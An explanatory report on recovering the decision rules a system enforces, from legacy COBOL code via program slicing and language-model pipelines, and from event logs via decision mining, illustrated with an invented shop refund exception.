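# Recovering the decision rules a system enforces, from legacy code to trained models

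## What it means to recover a rule from a running system

A business rule is a statement that sets how an organisation decides, computes or restricts something, such as who can get a refund. Many organisations run software that applies rules nobody has written down outside the program. Rule harvesting, which practitioners also call rule mining or rule extraction, means recovering those rules from existing code, data, logs, documents and users. Business analysts have done this since the 1990s, mostly on old program code. Researchers now attempt something similar with trained models, whose rules a person cannot read in code.

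The first widely cited definition of a business rule came from the Business Rules Group, an association of systems analysts. The group's final report, *Defining Business Rules* (Hay and Healy, 2000), calls it "a statement that defines or constrains some aspect of the business". The report adds that a rule must be atomic, meaning that it can't be split further without losing information. Its running example is a car rental company whose policy is to rent out only roadworthy cars. The person at the return desk can't act on that policy alone, so someone has to derive rules from it, such as one that sends a car for service once it has covered more than 5,000 miles since its last service.

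Later work refined the definition. *What the Business Rules Group (BRG) Has to Say About Business Rules*, on the trade site BRCommunity, explains that a rule is the meaning of a statement and not its wording, so the same rule written in English and French is still one rule. A rule must also be practicable, meaning that a person who understands it can look at a situation and see directly whether the business is complying. "Customers of ten years' standing have 45 days to return goods" is practicable, but "We look after loyal customers" is not.

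### Why the rules are missing

Hay and Healy observed that analysts had long documented an organisation's data and functions but neglected its constraints, which often stayed unstated until a programmer had to code them. The ageing code then becomes the only full record of them. *Information Technology* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines a legacy system as one that is outdated or obsolete. Such systems are usually still in use. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reviewed 69 federal legacy systems and identified the 11 most in need of modernisation, which were between 23 and 60 years old. The two at the Treasury run on assembly code and COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and the number of people who can maintain either is shrinking.

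Old code is a problem mainly when it is hard to read. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) describes COBOL programs whose business logic grew through decades of small modifications without adequate documentation. According to Ahmed and Galib's *AgentModernize* (2026), the rules end up in conditional branches, exception handlers and configuration files. They are also mixed with code unrelated to the business, which ESJ's *Harvesting Business Rules in a Process Context* treats as the central difficulty in recovering them. For example, a line that compares a number of days with 45 may enforce a refund limit or control how long the computer keeps a log file, and the people who could tell which have often retired.

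An imaginary shop has a written policy that allows refunds of up to $500 within 30 days of purchase. For years, a program handled the requests and followed this policy, except that it gave people who had been customers for at least ten years 45 days, with the same $500 limit. No document mentions this exception. A manager may have asked for it in a memo that was lost, or a programmer may have forgotten to switch off a promotion. The shop has now replaced the program with a model trained on the program's past decisions.

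A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe training as gradually adjusting those numbers to reduce an error score, which is high when the model performs badly. At the shop, the training software ran past requests through the model, compared each output with the old program's decision, and changed the parameters slightly to shrink the difference. Nobody wrote a line about 30 days, 45 days or ten years into the model. If it treats long-standing customers differently, it does so through the combined effect of many parameters, and someone who opens the file sees only numbers.

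The old program, by contrast, contained the exception somewhere, and an analyst could have traced it by isolating the code that affects the refund decision (a program slice). This requires the source code, which organisations sometimes lose. *BlackBoxToBlueprint* (2025) presents a method for recovering readable rules from a legacy system's behaviour instead, but demonstrates it on only three small dummy systems.

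The shop's model may have learned the exception exactly, or it may have learned an approximate version that gives extra days to anyone with about eight years' standing. If the archive held few requests covered by the exception, the model may not have learned it at all.

### Intended, enforced and recovered

The intended specification, the enforced rule and the recovered rule are easy to confuse. The intended specification is what the people responsible want the system to do, as far as they have written it down or someone can establish it. The enforced rule is the pattern the running system's decisions actually follow, whether or not anyone intended it. "System" here means everything that shapes the decision in use, including thresholds and staff overrides as well as the program or model. The recovered rule is the analyst's explicit statement of an enforced rule, and it may be wrong or incomplete.

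The confusion arises partly because the same sentence can be used for all three. "Refunds up to 30 days and up to $500" is the shop's policy, and it is also what an analyst might write down after trying a few ordinary requests on the old program. The sentence is correct as policy, because the shop decides its own policy, but it is false as a description of the program, because the program gave a refund to a customer of twelve years who returned an $80 kettle on day 40.

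Hay and Healy treat business rules as a reality in the organisation, independent of any analyst's attempt to structure them. But the 45-day exception fits awkwardly with the later industry standard. According to BRCommunity, that standard reserves the term "business rule" for rules under business jurisdiction, meaning that some authority can change or discard them at its own discretion. The shop has the authority to drop the exception but cannot use that authority while it does not know the exception exists. Calling the exception an enforced rule leaves open whether the business ever adopted it.

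Rudner and Toner draw a related distinction for machine learning between the ideal specification, which is what the designers want, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does once in use. Between the two they place the design specification, the simplified target that the designers give to the training process. Such a target caused trouble in Amazon's experimental résumé-screening tool. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, and it learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The refund model was likewise trained to decide as the old program had, so its target included the 45-day exception, even though that exception contradicts the policy.

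Their scheme treats revealed behaviour as something people observe, so it has no separate place for the recovered rule. But an analyst sees only a finite number of decisions and has to generalise from them, and the generalisation can be wrong even when every observation is right.

### Fidelity, conformance and accuracy

Each pair among the three gives a comparison.

| What the analyst compares | Name and meaning | In the refund case |
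|---|---|---|
| Recovered rule and enforced rule | Fidelity: the share of cases on which the recovered rule gives the same decision as the system | Does "45 days after ten years' standing" predict what the model decides? |
| Enforced rule and intended specification | Conformance: agreement between the system's decisions and the intended specification | Does the model refuse every request after day 30? |
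| Recovered rule and intended specification | No settled name | Does the analyst's sentence match the written policy? |

Comparing the recovered rule with the policy is easy because it requires only the two texts, but how much the result shows about conformance depends on fidelity. Whenever the system and the policy disagree on a case, the recovered rule must disagree with at least one of them, so conformance is at least fidelity plus the agreement between the two texts, minus one. If a recovered rule matches the system on 98% of cases and the policy on 95% of the same cases, the system matches the policy on at least 93%. If fidelity is unknown, this calculation gives no lower bound on conformance. An analyst who wrongly recovers "30 days, $500" from the old program will find a perfect match with the policy and report that the program conforms when it doesn't.

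Fidelity also depends on which cases are used to measure it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested surrogates, which are simpler, readable models fitted to reproduce another model's outputs. Each surrogate was meant to explain the model's behaviour around one input. On synthetic data, the mean squared disagreement with the model was 0.109 close to those inputs and 0.054 over the wider neighbourhoods, so it was about twice as large near the inputs being explained. Likewise, if the model has learned the exception, the "30 days, $500" rule would agree with it on nearly all daily traffic but fail for the long-standing customers who come back between day 31 and day 45.

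A recovered rule can match all of a system's past decisions without relying on the same inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares open language models with closed ones and finds that two models can make the same predictions even when different inputs drive them. Suppose the shop's model relies on low customer numbers, which belong to old accounts. A recovered rule based on ten years' standing would match every past decision, but it would stop matching new ones once the shop renumbered its accounts.

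Accuracy, unlike fidelity, measures agreement with correct labels established outside the system. Burger points out that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce the errors of the model it copies, so fidelity and accuracy need separate tests. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show how much the two can differ. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, describe models that predict death or dependency after a stroke. Its descriptions matched the models' scores closely, with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. It also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models that had no planted flaws, but only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later.

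The correct label for a stroke model is whether the patient was alive after six months. A refund has no such outcome, so somebody must choose the labels. If the shop takes them from the written policy, accuracy and conformance are the same. If it takes them from the old program's archive, as it did for training, a model with perfect accuracy will break the policy for every long-standing customer who returns goods in the extra fifteen days. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy without knowing where the labels came from.

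### Who needs recovered rules

Teams that replace a system need its rules as a specification. *CoSTAR* (2026), a study of COBOL summaries, lists the business rules that a new system must preserve among the things engineers have to recover, usually with few experts and incomplete documents. A team that gets a rule wrong builds the wrong system and may not notice. Ahmed and Galib report on a telecom program that was translated into a modern language. The translation compiled without errors but silently dropped an exemption for suspended accounts that had been in production for fifteen years. In one of their test scenarios, the program blocks orders from suspended accounts, but an exemption of this kind lets through an order to disconnect.

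Preserving everything isn't a safe default either. jbcodeforce's *Rule Harvesting*, a practitioner guide, recommends asking whether the business should still apply rules from 15 or 20 years ago. A team that has recovered the 45-day exception can ask the shop's managers that question and settle what to do about the mismatch. If the team has missed the exception, long-standing customers may lose the extra days without anyone deciding they should.

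Auditors and regulators need recovered rules as evidence, and a wrong rule can lead them to accuse or clear a system without grounds. The dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being African-American raised a defendant's score even after controlling for criminal history and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that the analysis assumed the score changes with age in a straight line, as the vendor's documentation also said. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line, but in the Broward data the line bends at about age 33 and again at about 50. After subtracting an age effect that bends, they found that the score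 does not necessarily depend on race.

The objection from Rudin and colleagues undermines ProPublica's inference but does not prove the score free of racial bias. They concede that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction, because only the designers have the formula. Both sides were arguing from recovered rules without knowing how closely those rules matched the real one.

People affected by a decision need to know the rule behind it to understand and contest it, and in the European Union they have a legal right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the data the firm disclosed to her certified very good creditworthiness, as heise online reported in *ECJ*. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that those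 responsible for such a decision must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". Disclosing an algorithm is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could help. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the Court said the firm must also explain a discrepancy between the actual profiling and the result communicated to her.

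The Court asked for what this report calls the enforced rule, and a person who receives a wrong account of that rule will contest the wrong thing or give up. Suppose the shop's model did learn the exception, and it refuses a refund on day 40 to a customer of twelve years because an account merger cut her recorded standing to nine years. The shop tells her that the limit is 30 days. She confirms this on her receipt and goes home, although correcting one date in her record would have got her the refund.

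## Extracting rules from legacy source code

Analysts usually start with the code because organisations often trust it more than any document, as Huang, Tsai and colleagues observed in *Business rule extraction from legacy code* (1996). In their method, software parses the program, maps how its statements depend on one another, and then classifies the variables. The most important variables become starting points for slicing, and users review the result. *Survey and Proposal of a Method for Business Rules Identification* (Radaelli Junior, Nascimento and Iochpe, 2011) shows that many later methods follow the same order.

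In a full project, the team first chooses which decisions are worth recovering. After extracting the rules, it removes conditions that exist only for technical reasons, restates each rule in business language, notes where it appears in the code, and has experts check it.

### From a whole system to one variable

Choosing which decisions to recover comes first because reading code takes a lot of work and much of it contains no business rule. In 2002 BT, the British telecoms company, tried a manual method on an old system that it was about to migrate. Inspecting the source by hand produced valid rules, but the effort grew with the size and complexity of the system, not the number of rules found, so a large program with three rules could take more work than a small one with thirty. A cut-down version of the method, designed in response, only estimates how many rules a program is likely to yield,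 so that a team can assign its few experts to the programs likely to yield the most. Even a single rule may deserve the effort if it moves money or customers dispute it, and both are true of the shop's refund rule.

Parsing turns the source text into a tree that records which statement sits inside which branch. The framework in *Extracting Business Rules from COBOL* (Cosentino, Cabot and colleagues, 2013), developed within IBM France, keeps the tree in one-to-one correspondence with the code so that no information is lost at the start. The team has to parse the data declarations as well as the logic. A COBOL program declares its fields and their starting values in a data division, puts its logic in a procedure division, and may take some declarations from shared files called copybooks. If the team leaves out the declarations, it can end up with a rule that has no numbers in it.

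The software then connects the statements in a dependency graph. A statement is data dependent on another if it may use a value that the other sets, and control dependent if the other determines whether it runs. The refund exception involves both kinds of dependency. The ten-year condition determines whether the statement granting extra days runs, and the final decision is data dependent on those extra days.

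The next step is to pick the variables that carry business meaning. Cosentino and colleagues offer three automatic tests, which select variables that calculations change, variables that the program reads in or displays, and variables that appear in conditions. Their demonstration program, in which a customer buys food, has 17 variables. The condition test keeps 15 of them, so it hardly narrows the search, while the input-and-output test keeps only two. Starting from outputs is usually better, since any decision that affects someone has to show up in an output. The analyst should check every output, however, because a program may show one result on the screen and write another to a file.

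### Slicing the refund program

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) describes slicing as reducing a program to a minimal form that still produces a chosen part of its behaviour. The analyst chooses that part by naming a statement and a variable, a pair that *Program Slicing Techniques and Its Applications* (Sasirekha, Robert and Hemalatha, 2011) calls the slicing criterion. According to Weiser, finding a slice is unsolvable in general, so tools approximate it by following the flow of data. They keep every statement that might matter, which often makes the slice larger than it needs to be.

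Suppose the shop's old program contained the lines below. Line 1 comes from the data division and the others from the procedure division. `MOVE` stores a value in a variable, `PERFORM` runs a named block of code and then returns, and a full stop closes an `IF`.

```
 1  77  WS-EXTRA  PIC 99  VALUE 15.

 2  IF FILE-STATUS NOT = "00" GO TO FILE-ERROR.
 3  MOVE "N" TO WS-APPROVED.
 4  MOVE 30 TO WS-LIMIT.
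 5  IF CUST-YEARS >= 10
 6      ADD WS-EXTRA TO WS-LIMIT.
 7  IF LOG-DAYS > 45
 8      PERFORM DELETE-LOG.
 9  IF WS-DAYS <= WS-LIMIT AND WS-AMOUNT <= 500
10      MOVE "Y" TO WS-APPROVED.
11  DISPLAY WS-APPROVED.
```

The program outputs the approval at line 11, so the criterion is line 11 and the variable `WS-APPROVED`. The analyst or tool works backwards from there.

1. Lines 3 and 10 set `WS-APPROVED`, so both join the slice.
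2. Line 10 runs only if the condition on line 9 holds, so line 9 joins.
3. Line 9 uses three variables. The days since purchase and the amount come in with the request, but lines 4 and 6 set `WS-LIMIT`, so both of those join.
4. Line 6 runs only if the condition on line 5 holds, and it adds `WS-EXTRA`, which gets its value on line 1. Lines 5 and 1 join.
5. Line 2 can send the program to its error routine before it reaches any of this, so line 2 joins as well.

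Lines 7 and 8 stay out as long as `DELETE-LOG` changes none of these variables and always returns. The tool has to follow the `PERFORM` to check this.

The exception is now visible. The limit starts at 30 days, and the program adds 15 for customers of at least ten years' standing, making it 45. The twelve-year customer who returned an $80 kettle on day 40 therefore passes both conditions on line 9. The number 45 appears only on line 7, where it controls the deletion of log files, so an analyst who searched the source for "45" would have missed the lines that implement the exception.

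This slice is static, so it covers every path through the program, whatever the input. A dynamic slice follows a single run. If that run processed a customer of two years' standing, line 6 would never execute and the slice would omit the exception. Radaelli Junior and colleagues recommend static slicing for business rules because it represents all the branches a program can take. A forward slice starting from `CUST-YEARS` would collect everything that a customer's standing affects, which the shop would want to see before dropping the exception.

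### Separating business rules from technical conditions

Line 2 belongs in the slice, but it only checks whether the program could read the customer file, which is not a matter of policy. Slicing cannot distinguish such a check from a business condition, because both affect whether an approval appears on the screen.

Cosentino and colleagues tested their framework on an IBM application of about 6,500 lines that manages flights and pilots. Four COBOL experts had two hours to judge the rules extracted for a few business variables. All four found the rules complete for those variables and useful for understanding the code. Their only complaint was that some rules still contained technical statements, such as end-of-file tests.

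Hatano, Ishio and colleagues (2014) developed a filter for this in *Extraction of Conditional Statements for Understanding Business Rules*. It first deletes every path that never reaches the output. In the refund program, this removes the jump from line 2 to the error routine. Line 2 then leads only to line 3, so it is no longer a branch and the filter drops it. The filter keeps line 5 because the program can still either run line 6 or skip it.

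Eight reverse-engineering specialists at a company tested the filter. Each specialist sorted the conditions in two long pieces of Java code into relevant and irrelevant, once with the tool's annotations and once without. The annotations made them significantly more accurate but not significantly faster, since they still read all the code. The specialists later agreed that 17 conditions were relevant. The tool had marked 14 of these, along with eight that they considered irrelevant, so it is better for checking a specialist's judgment than for replacing it.

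The filter can also remove real rules. In Hatano and colleagues' example, a facility charges children $5, students $10 and adults $15, and the program stops if a child is entered as a premium member. The filter drops that last condition because it doesn't affect the fee, but "children may not become premium members" is still a business rule. If the shop's program turned away blocked accounts with an early jump like the one on line 2, the filter would remove that rule too. A careful analyst therefore lists the discarded conditions separately and reviews them.

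### Restating the rule and checking it

What remains is still code. Cosentino and colleagues attach a dictionary that replaces `QT-MEAT` with "quantity meat" and `<` with "less than". The output is easier to read, but it keeps the structure of the program, and a manager would struggle to say whether it is right. A business rule should also be atomic, and the refund slice contains three rules:

- A refund may not exceed $500.
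- A customer of less than ten years' standing has 30 days to return goods.
- A customer of at least ten years' standing has 45 days.

Google Cloud's *Extract business rules*, the documentation for a mainframe assessment tool, describes output in Gherkin, a plain-text language that software teams also use to specify tests. This format is useful because people can run a rule written as a test.

Each rule should include the program name and line numbers it came from, such as lines 1, 4 to 6, and 9 for the 45-day rule. A reviewer can then check the rule against the code, and a developer can find the place to change. The locations also help show when a rule applies. ESJ suggests making a table of the lines that carry out each business activity and joining it to the table of rules. If an activity occupies lines 750 to 900 of a program and a rule sits at lines 810 to 815, the rule belongs to that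 activity.

Experts then have to check whether the code enforces each rule and whether the business still wants it. Radaelli Junior and colleagues consider this check unavoidable because no published method identified rules automatically with acceptable accuracy. Reviewers are better at spotting a wrong rule than a missing one. A manager who reads "30 days" and "$500" on a list will probably approve both without thinking of the ten-year customers, whom the list doesn't mention. It helps to give reviewers the slice as well as the list, and to ask them for cases in which each rule wouldn't hold.

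### Searching by pattern

Slicing needs a tool that can handle the language, including its local dialect. Many teams have instead searched the code for patterns that tend to mark business rules. A 2007 ESJ article describes the usual practice. An analyst notices, for example, that all the input checks in an application sit in routines with "-EDIT-" in their names, and searches for that string. Better tools search by grammar, so a query can return every test on a variable whose value comes from a screen. The team adjusts the criteria and reruns the query until the results seem satisfactory.

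ESJ names two weaknesses, false positives and missed rules, and the refund program has an example of each. Suppose an analyst searches for conditions on any variable with "DAYS" in its name. The search correctly returns line 9, but it also returns line 7, which concerns log files. It misses line 5, where the exception begins, because the condition there is about years. The analyst will notice line 7 and exclude names that contain "LOG". The results then look correct, so the analyst has no reason to search again. Repeated refinement removes false positives because people can see them, but it is much less effective at finding missed rules.

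Starting from error messages leaves a similar gap. Cosentino and colleagues describe an earlier manual approach that examines error-handling code, on the assumption that the conditions leading to an error may describe a broken business rule. They object that it skips calculations. The refund program raises no error for a late return and leaves the answer at "N". The exception to the rule is calculated by an addition on line 6.

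ESJ recommends combining automatic mining with manual review. Interviews can supply rules in clear business language, including ones that no program enforces. But people may forget rules that are in the code, and they can't say where the code enforces a rule.

### Language-model pipelines

ESJ noted in 2007 that automatic mining software also could not produce a clear business description of a rule. Language models can, and this has changed the work more than any other development since slicing. They are less dependable at finding all the rules in a large system, so the more careful designs use conventional analysis for that.

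*Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I Code* (Kalohia, 2026) describes a design that combines program analysis with a language model, applied to 3.4 million lines of code at a financial firm. A parser and flow analysis first extract facts about calls, database tables and the movement of fields. The model receives these facts and fills in a fixed form for each rule. Further checks confirm that every program and field the model mentions exists in the parsed code, and each rule links to its source lines. Analysts accept or correct the output, and their corrections go into later prompts. In informal trials, the model alone produced more invented content and covered the structure of the programs less well.

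To measure quality, the project chose 158 of the 881 programs with experts' help, covering the main types, and compiled a reference set of 984 business rules. Kalohia reports 93% agreement with the experts' rules. Two experts judged sampled rules, and a third settled their disagreements. Elsewhere Kalohia calls the same figure precision, the share of the tool's rules that are correct. Precision doesn't count rules the tool missed, so the 93% doesn't measure how much of the business logic the tool recovered. Kalohia gives no figure for missed rules but names "occasional missed rules" as a main remaining limitation.

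The comparison with manual analysis covers four kinds of code. CICS is IBM's system for online transactions, and JCL is the language for specifying which jobs a mainframe runs.

| Workload | Lines of code | Errors, manual | Errors, tool | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online COBOL | 1.7 million | 2,230 | 2,398 | 3.34 times |
| Batch COBOL | 1.1 million | 1,789 | 1,935 | 3.20 times |
| CICS | 480,000 | 898 | 1,022 | 3.27 times |
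| JCL | 122,000 | 575 | 595 | 3.25 times |

The tool made more errors than the analysts in every row, 458 more in total, or about 8%. Kalohia's average difference of 0.02 percentage points looks much smaller because it divides the errors by the number of lines, and most lines contain no rule to get wrong. The tool also cut the work from roughly 10,900 hours to 3,300, though the manual hours may be an estimate, since the pace is exactly 312.5 lines an hour in three of the four workloads. Even so, a team that used a small part of the saved time for a second review could probably make up the difference in errors, provided that the reviewers could spot the errors.

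*LLM Vs Rule-Based* (Chiranjeevi and Chimalakonda, 2025) compares a language model with a conventional tool for extracting rules from COBOL programs. The conventional tool, COBREX, is an open-source project from RISHA Lab that builds a graph of the paths through a program and extracts rules from it. The paper introduces COBRAIN, which prompts a language model with a few worked examples to extract and summarise the rules. Every rule COBRAIN extracted matched one from COBREX, but COBRAIN found only about 75% of COBREX's rules. Against a reference set compiled by hand, COBRAIN had an F1 score of 0.73 and COBREX 0.59. F1 combines the share of extracted rules that are correct with the share of true rules found.

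If both tests used the same programs and COBREX also found everything that COBRAIN found, COBRAIN must have outperformed COBREX by leaving out false rules. In that case, the model worked as a filter, which is useful because slices and path graphs let through so much technical code. These results don't show that a model finds rules that program analysis would miss.

### Where extraction goes wrong

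Missed rules are the hardest failure to measure, because counting them requires a complete list to compare with. Ahmed and Galib tested AgentModernize, a chain of language-model agents that extracts rules, turns them into a specification and writes new code from it, on eight programs they wrote for the purpose. The programs were 195 to 310 lines long and contained 106 known rules in total. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date, AgentModernize missed eight of the 106. Three of those were in a single program, where thresholds for escalating faults sat inside nested conditions. On another program it listed 25 rules where the reference had 12, and Ahmed and Galib describe the extra ones as plausible. Some may be trivial rules that they deliberately left out. Others may be real rules that the person who compiled the reference overlooked. That person started from a list drafted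 by GPT-4o, a related model, so a rule that both models tend to miss might be missing from the reference too.

The code that AgentModernize wrote from these specifications passed only 23% of the behaviour tests on average. Ahmed and Galib attribute the low pass rate to code generation rather than extraction, which is plausible because some of the generated programs didn't run. Still, discarding the old system once the list of rules looks complete is risky, because a list can match the reference rule by rule and still fall well short of a working replacement.

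The opposite error is to report dead code as live policy. Suppose the shop's source also contained a block called `XMAS-RETURNS`, which allows 60 days for gifts, and that no other part of the program had called it since 2009. A model that summarises the code block by block will describe this rule in the same way as the live ones. A call graph, which records which blocks call which others, shows that nothing calls it. Dead rules are harder to detect when the call is still there but depends on a setting that nobody switches on any more. A static slice keeps such a rule because it is computed for all possible inputs. The analyst needs the current settings or the execution logs to find out whether the rule still operates.

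Some rules depend on values declared outside the program's logic. In *CoSTAR*, the example program compares a completion rate with a threshold, but the threshold's value, 0.80, is set in the data division. A summary of the logic alone would mention the threshold but omit its value. Similarly, if someone summarised only lines 2 to 11 of the shop's program, the summary would include the "extra" days for long-standing customers but leave out the number, 15. Declarations can also change a rule in less obvious ways. If the program declared `WS-AMOUNT` as three whole digits, COBOL would drop the cents when it stored the amount, and a refund of $500.80 would pass the $500 limit.

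*CoSTAR* deals with this by finding the relevant declarations and explaining them to the model before it writes the summary. In tests on a company's own COBOL, a small model trained to work this way produced summaries about 8% more complete than those of the much larger model the company was using. The training will account for part of that gain. Such methods don't help if the limits are in a database. If the shop had kept a table with one row per class of customer, the slice would end at the statement that reads the table, and the 45 days would be a value in one of its rows. The analyst would then have to export the table and record the date, because a clerk can change the rule without changing the program.

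The last common failure is a fluent but wrong description. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* gives two examples from a public credit-card application. One summary stated that a block of code "generates reports", although the code produces three types of report with different selection criteria. Another covered the code reasonably well but misdescribed how its nested `PERFORM` statements passed control. Experts found 8 of the 30 summaries in the results table unfit for use without correction. The paper proposes to catch such cases by comparing summaries from several models and by scoring each summary for the model's uncertainty and for coverage of the code. The reported test used only uncertainty and coverage. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries with high scores. The paper acknowledges that comparing models cannot reveal an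 error they all make.

Running the old program avoids that problem. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) tests AI-written descriptions of 200 COBOL programs from public repositories by extracting each description's claims about behaviour and running the original program to check them. The five systems tested, some of which newer models have since replaced, scored between 89% and 91% on this measure. Their scores for documentation quality ranged from 68% to 96%, and the system with the lowest documentation score tied for the highest on behaviour. How well a description reads is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. More than 80% of the 28 participants in COBRAIN's user study found its rules easier to understand than COBREX's, but they were judging clarity, so the study doesn't show that COBRAIN's rules are more accurate.

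Execution checks can also miss errors if the inputs are poorly chosen. Suppose a tester checks the claim that the shop's program refuses refunds after day 30 by running it with a request on day 31 from a customer of two years' standing. The program refuses, so the claim passes. Only a customer with at least ten years' standing would expose the error, and a tester who doesn't suspect the exception has no particular reason to try one. The slice shows that `CUST-YEARS` affects the result, which gives the tester a reason to test long-standing customers. A good practice is to run the program with values on each side of every condition in the slice, here nine years and ten, days 30 and 31, days 45 and 46, and $500 and $501.

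BRCommunity's *Business Rules Discovery from Existing Applications* points out that manual processes and external systems may apply rules that the application's code doesn't contain, so a team has to reconcile the rules it finds in the code with documents and with accounts from the people who do the work.

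## Extracting rules from logs, users and working practice

An analyst who has read all the code still doesn't know which rules staff apply by hand. Houwer (2020), in *Human decision point mining in semi-automated workflows*, points out that such rules can differ from one employee to the next. Suppose the clerks at the shop's returns desk turn away opened headphones for hygiene reasons and never enter these requests. The rule then appears in neither the program nor its records.

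Staff also find ways around the rules that a program does enforce. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines workarounds as intentional deviations from prescribed processes and studies them among nurses in a Dutch hospital. At the shop, a clerk who wants to refund a $600 oven might enter two requests for $300. The program applies its $500 limit correctly to each, yet the customer gets $600. Other code, like the program's block for Christmas returns, has no effect because no case ever reaches it. To find out which rules are applied to real cases, the analyst needs records of past cases and help from the people who handle them.

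### Decision mining step by step

The records are usually event logs. Each entry identifies a case, such as one insurance claim, and an activity, such as registering the claim. Most systems add the time, the person responsible and some data. Decision mining uses these entries to learn which attributes determine the branch a case takes. *Decision Mining in Business Processes* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2006) explains the procedure using the example of an insurer that handles liability claims.

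1. Find the decision points. Software reconstructs the process from the order of the activities in the log. Staff register a claim, carry out either a full check or a simpler check of the policy alone, evaluate the claim, and then pay or reject it. A decision point is any place where the process can continue in more than one way, such as the choice between the two checks.
2. Turn each decision point into a classification problem. Every past claim becomes a row in a table. The last column records which check took place, and the others hold the attributes that staff had entered by then, namely the amount, the customer's number and the type of policy. The outcome of the evaluation stays out of this table because it comes later.
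3. Fit a decision tree. An algorithm looks for the attribute and the value that best separate the claims with a full check from the rest, splits the table there, and repeats the search within each part.
4. Read off the rule. Each path through the tree joins its conditions with "and". If several paths end in the same outcome, "or" joins the paths.

A few invented rows show how this works.

| Amount | Policy type | Check carried out |
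|---|---|---|
| 300 | Normal | Policy only |
| 700 | Normal | Full |
| 450 | Premium | Policy only |
| 900 | Premium | Policy only |

The tree can first separate premium from normal policies, since premium claims never get the full check. It then splits the normal claims by amount. In Rozinat and van der Aalst's example, the resulting rule gives a claim the full check if the policy is normal and the amount is above 500, and the simpler check otherwise. The four rows above would fit any limit from 300 to just under 700, so an analyst needs claims just below and just above 500 to locate the limit precisely.

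The log doesn't record why premium customers don't go through the full check. Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest that certain guarantees may be the reason, but someone at the insurer would have to confirm that.

Analysts still mostly use decision trees because people can read them. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (2026) describes a more recent method that uses neural networks to predict the next step at a decision point. The method estimates how much each attribute contributed to a prediction but does not produce an explicit rule.

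### When the log lacks the deciding attribute

Suppose the shop's log contains 1,000 requests for refunds of $500 or less. It records the day of the return and the outcome, but not how long the person has been a customer.

| Day of return | Requests | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 31 to 45 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| After 45 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The 12 approvals in the middle row went to customers of at least ten years. The log doesn't record customer tenure, so a tree can't separate these approvals from the 48 refusals and predicts the majority outcome, refusal, for everything after day 30. This rule matches 988 of the 1,000 decisions and agrees with the written policy, so an analyst could easily report it as the enforced rule and attribute the 12 approvals to clerical error. If the log had included tenure, the tree could have split the middle row at ten years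 and recovered the exception.

The 12 approvals are the only evidence of the exception in this log, so the analyst should examine the cases a mined rule gets wrong before dismissing them. None of the 12 came after day 45, which would be unlikely if they were random errors. Looking up the customers' accounts would then show what they have in common. De Leoni and Mannhardt's *Decision Discovery in Business Processes* describes a technique that automates part of this search. It fits a second tree to the cases the first one misclassified and adds the new rules to the old ones, so the same conditions can lead to more than one outcome. For the shop, it could show that late requests are sometimes approved. It couldn't show which ones, but the result would alert the analyst that a factor missing from the log may decide the outcome.

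De Leoni and Mannhardt use "noise" for the wrong or unusual decisions that turn up in a fraction of cases. Tree-fitting algorithms tolerate noise, which is useful when a clerk has pressed the wrong key but harmful when the unusual decisions follow a rule. De Leoni and Mannhardt report that, in a Dutch hospital's billing process, a method designed to tell rare rules from random noise found six infrequent paths that depended on recorded attributes. One path occurred mostly for two types of case. An expert recognised both as exceptions, one for intensive care and the other for cases in which staff could not obtain a billing code. Another path led from a failed code straight to a bill. The expert could not explain this path, and an analyst who had removed rare paths at the start would not have known to ask about it.

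Sometimes a decision depends on other cases. If the shop stopped paying refunds once the day's total reached $5,000, no attribute of a refused request would explain the refusal. Standard decision mining would miss such a rule because it treats each case separately. *Discovery of Decision Synchronization Patterns from Event Logs* (2026) uses decision trees to discover rules that span several cases.

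### Correlations that look like rules

A tree will use any attribute that helps to predict the branch, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. Rozinat and van der Aalst give a second example, a postal survey in which each case either times out or continues with an answer. The mined "rule" is that cases often time out if the documents were sent by letter or shortly before Christmas. This is not a business rule, because it describes how slowly people reply and nobody at the survey company decided it, but the company can use it to set better deadlines.

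Likewise, if the shop's log contained customer numbers, a tree might contain a rule that customers with low numbers get 45 days, although the program never uses the number.

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021), in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, examined whether accurate rules are also meaningful. They ran three tree-based methods on three data sets, fitting each rule on 90% of the cases and testing it on the rest. One data set simulated 2,000 workpieces that pass inspection if three measurements lie within the tolerances on a technical drawing. A basic decision tree, which can only compare an attribute with a fixed number, classified every test case correctly. Its rule required, for example, that the first measurement lie above 19.5 and no higher than 80.5. The drawing allowed 20 to 80, and the tree's rule would fail if a drawing specified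 other limits. A method that also compared attributes with each other recovered all six real conditions.

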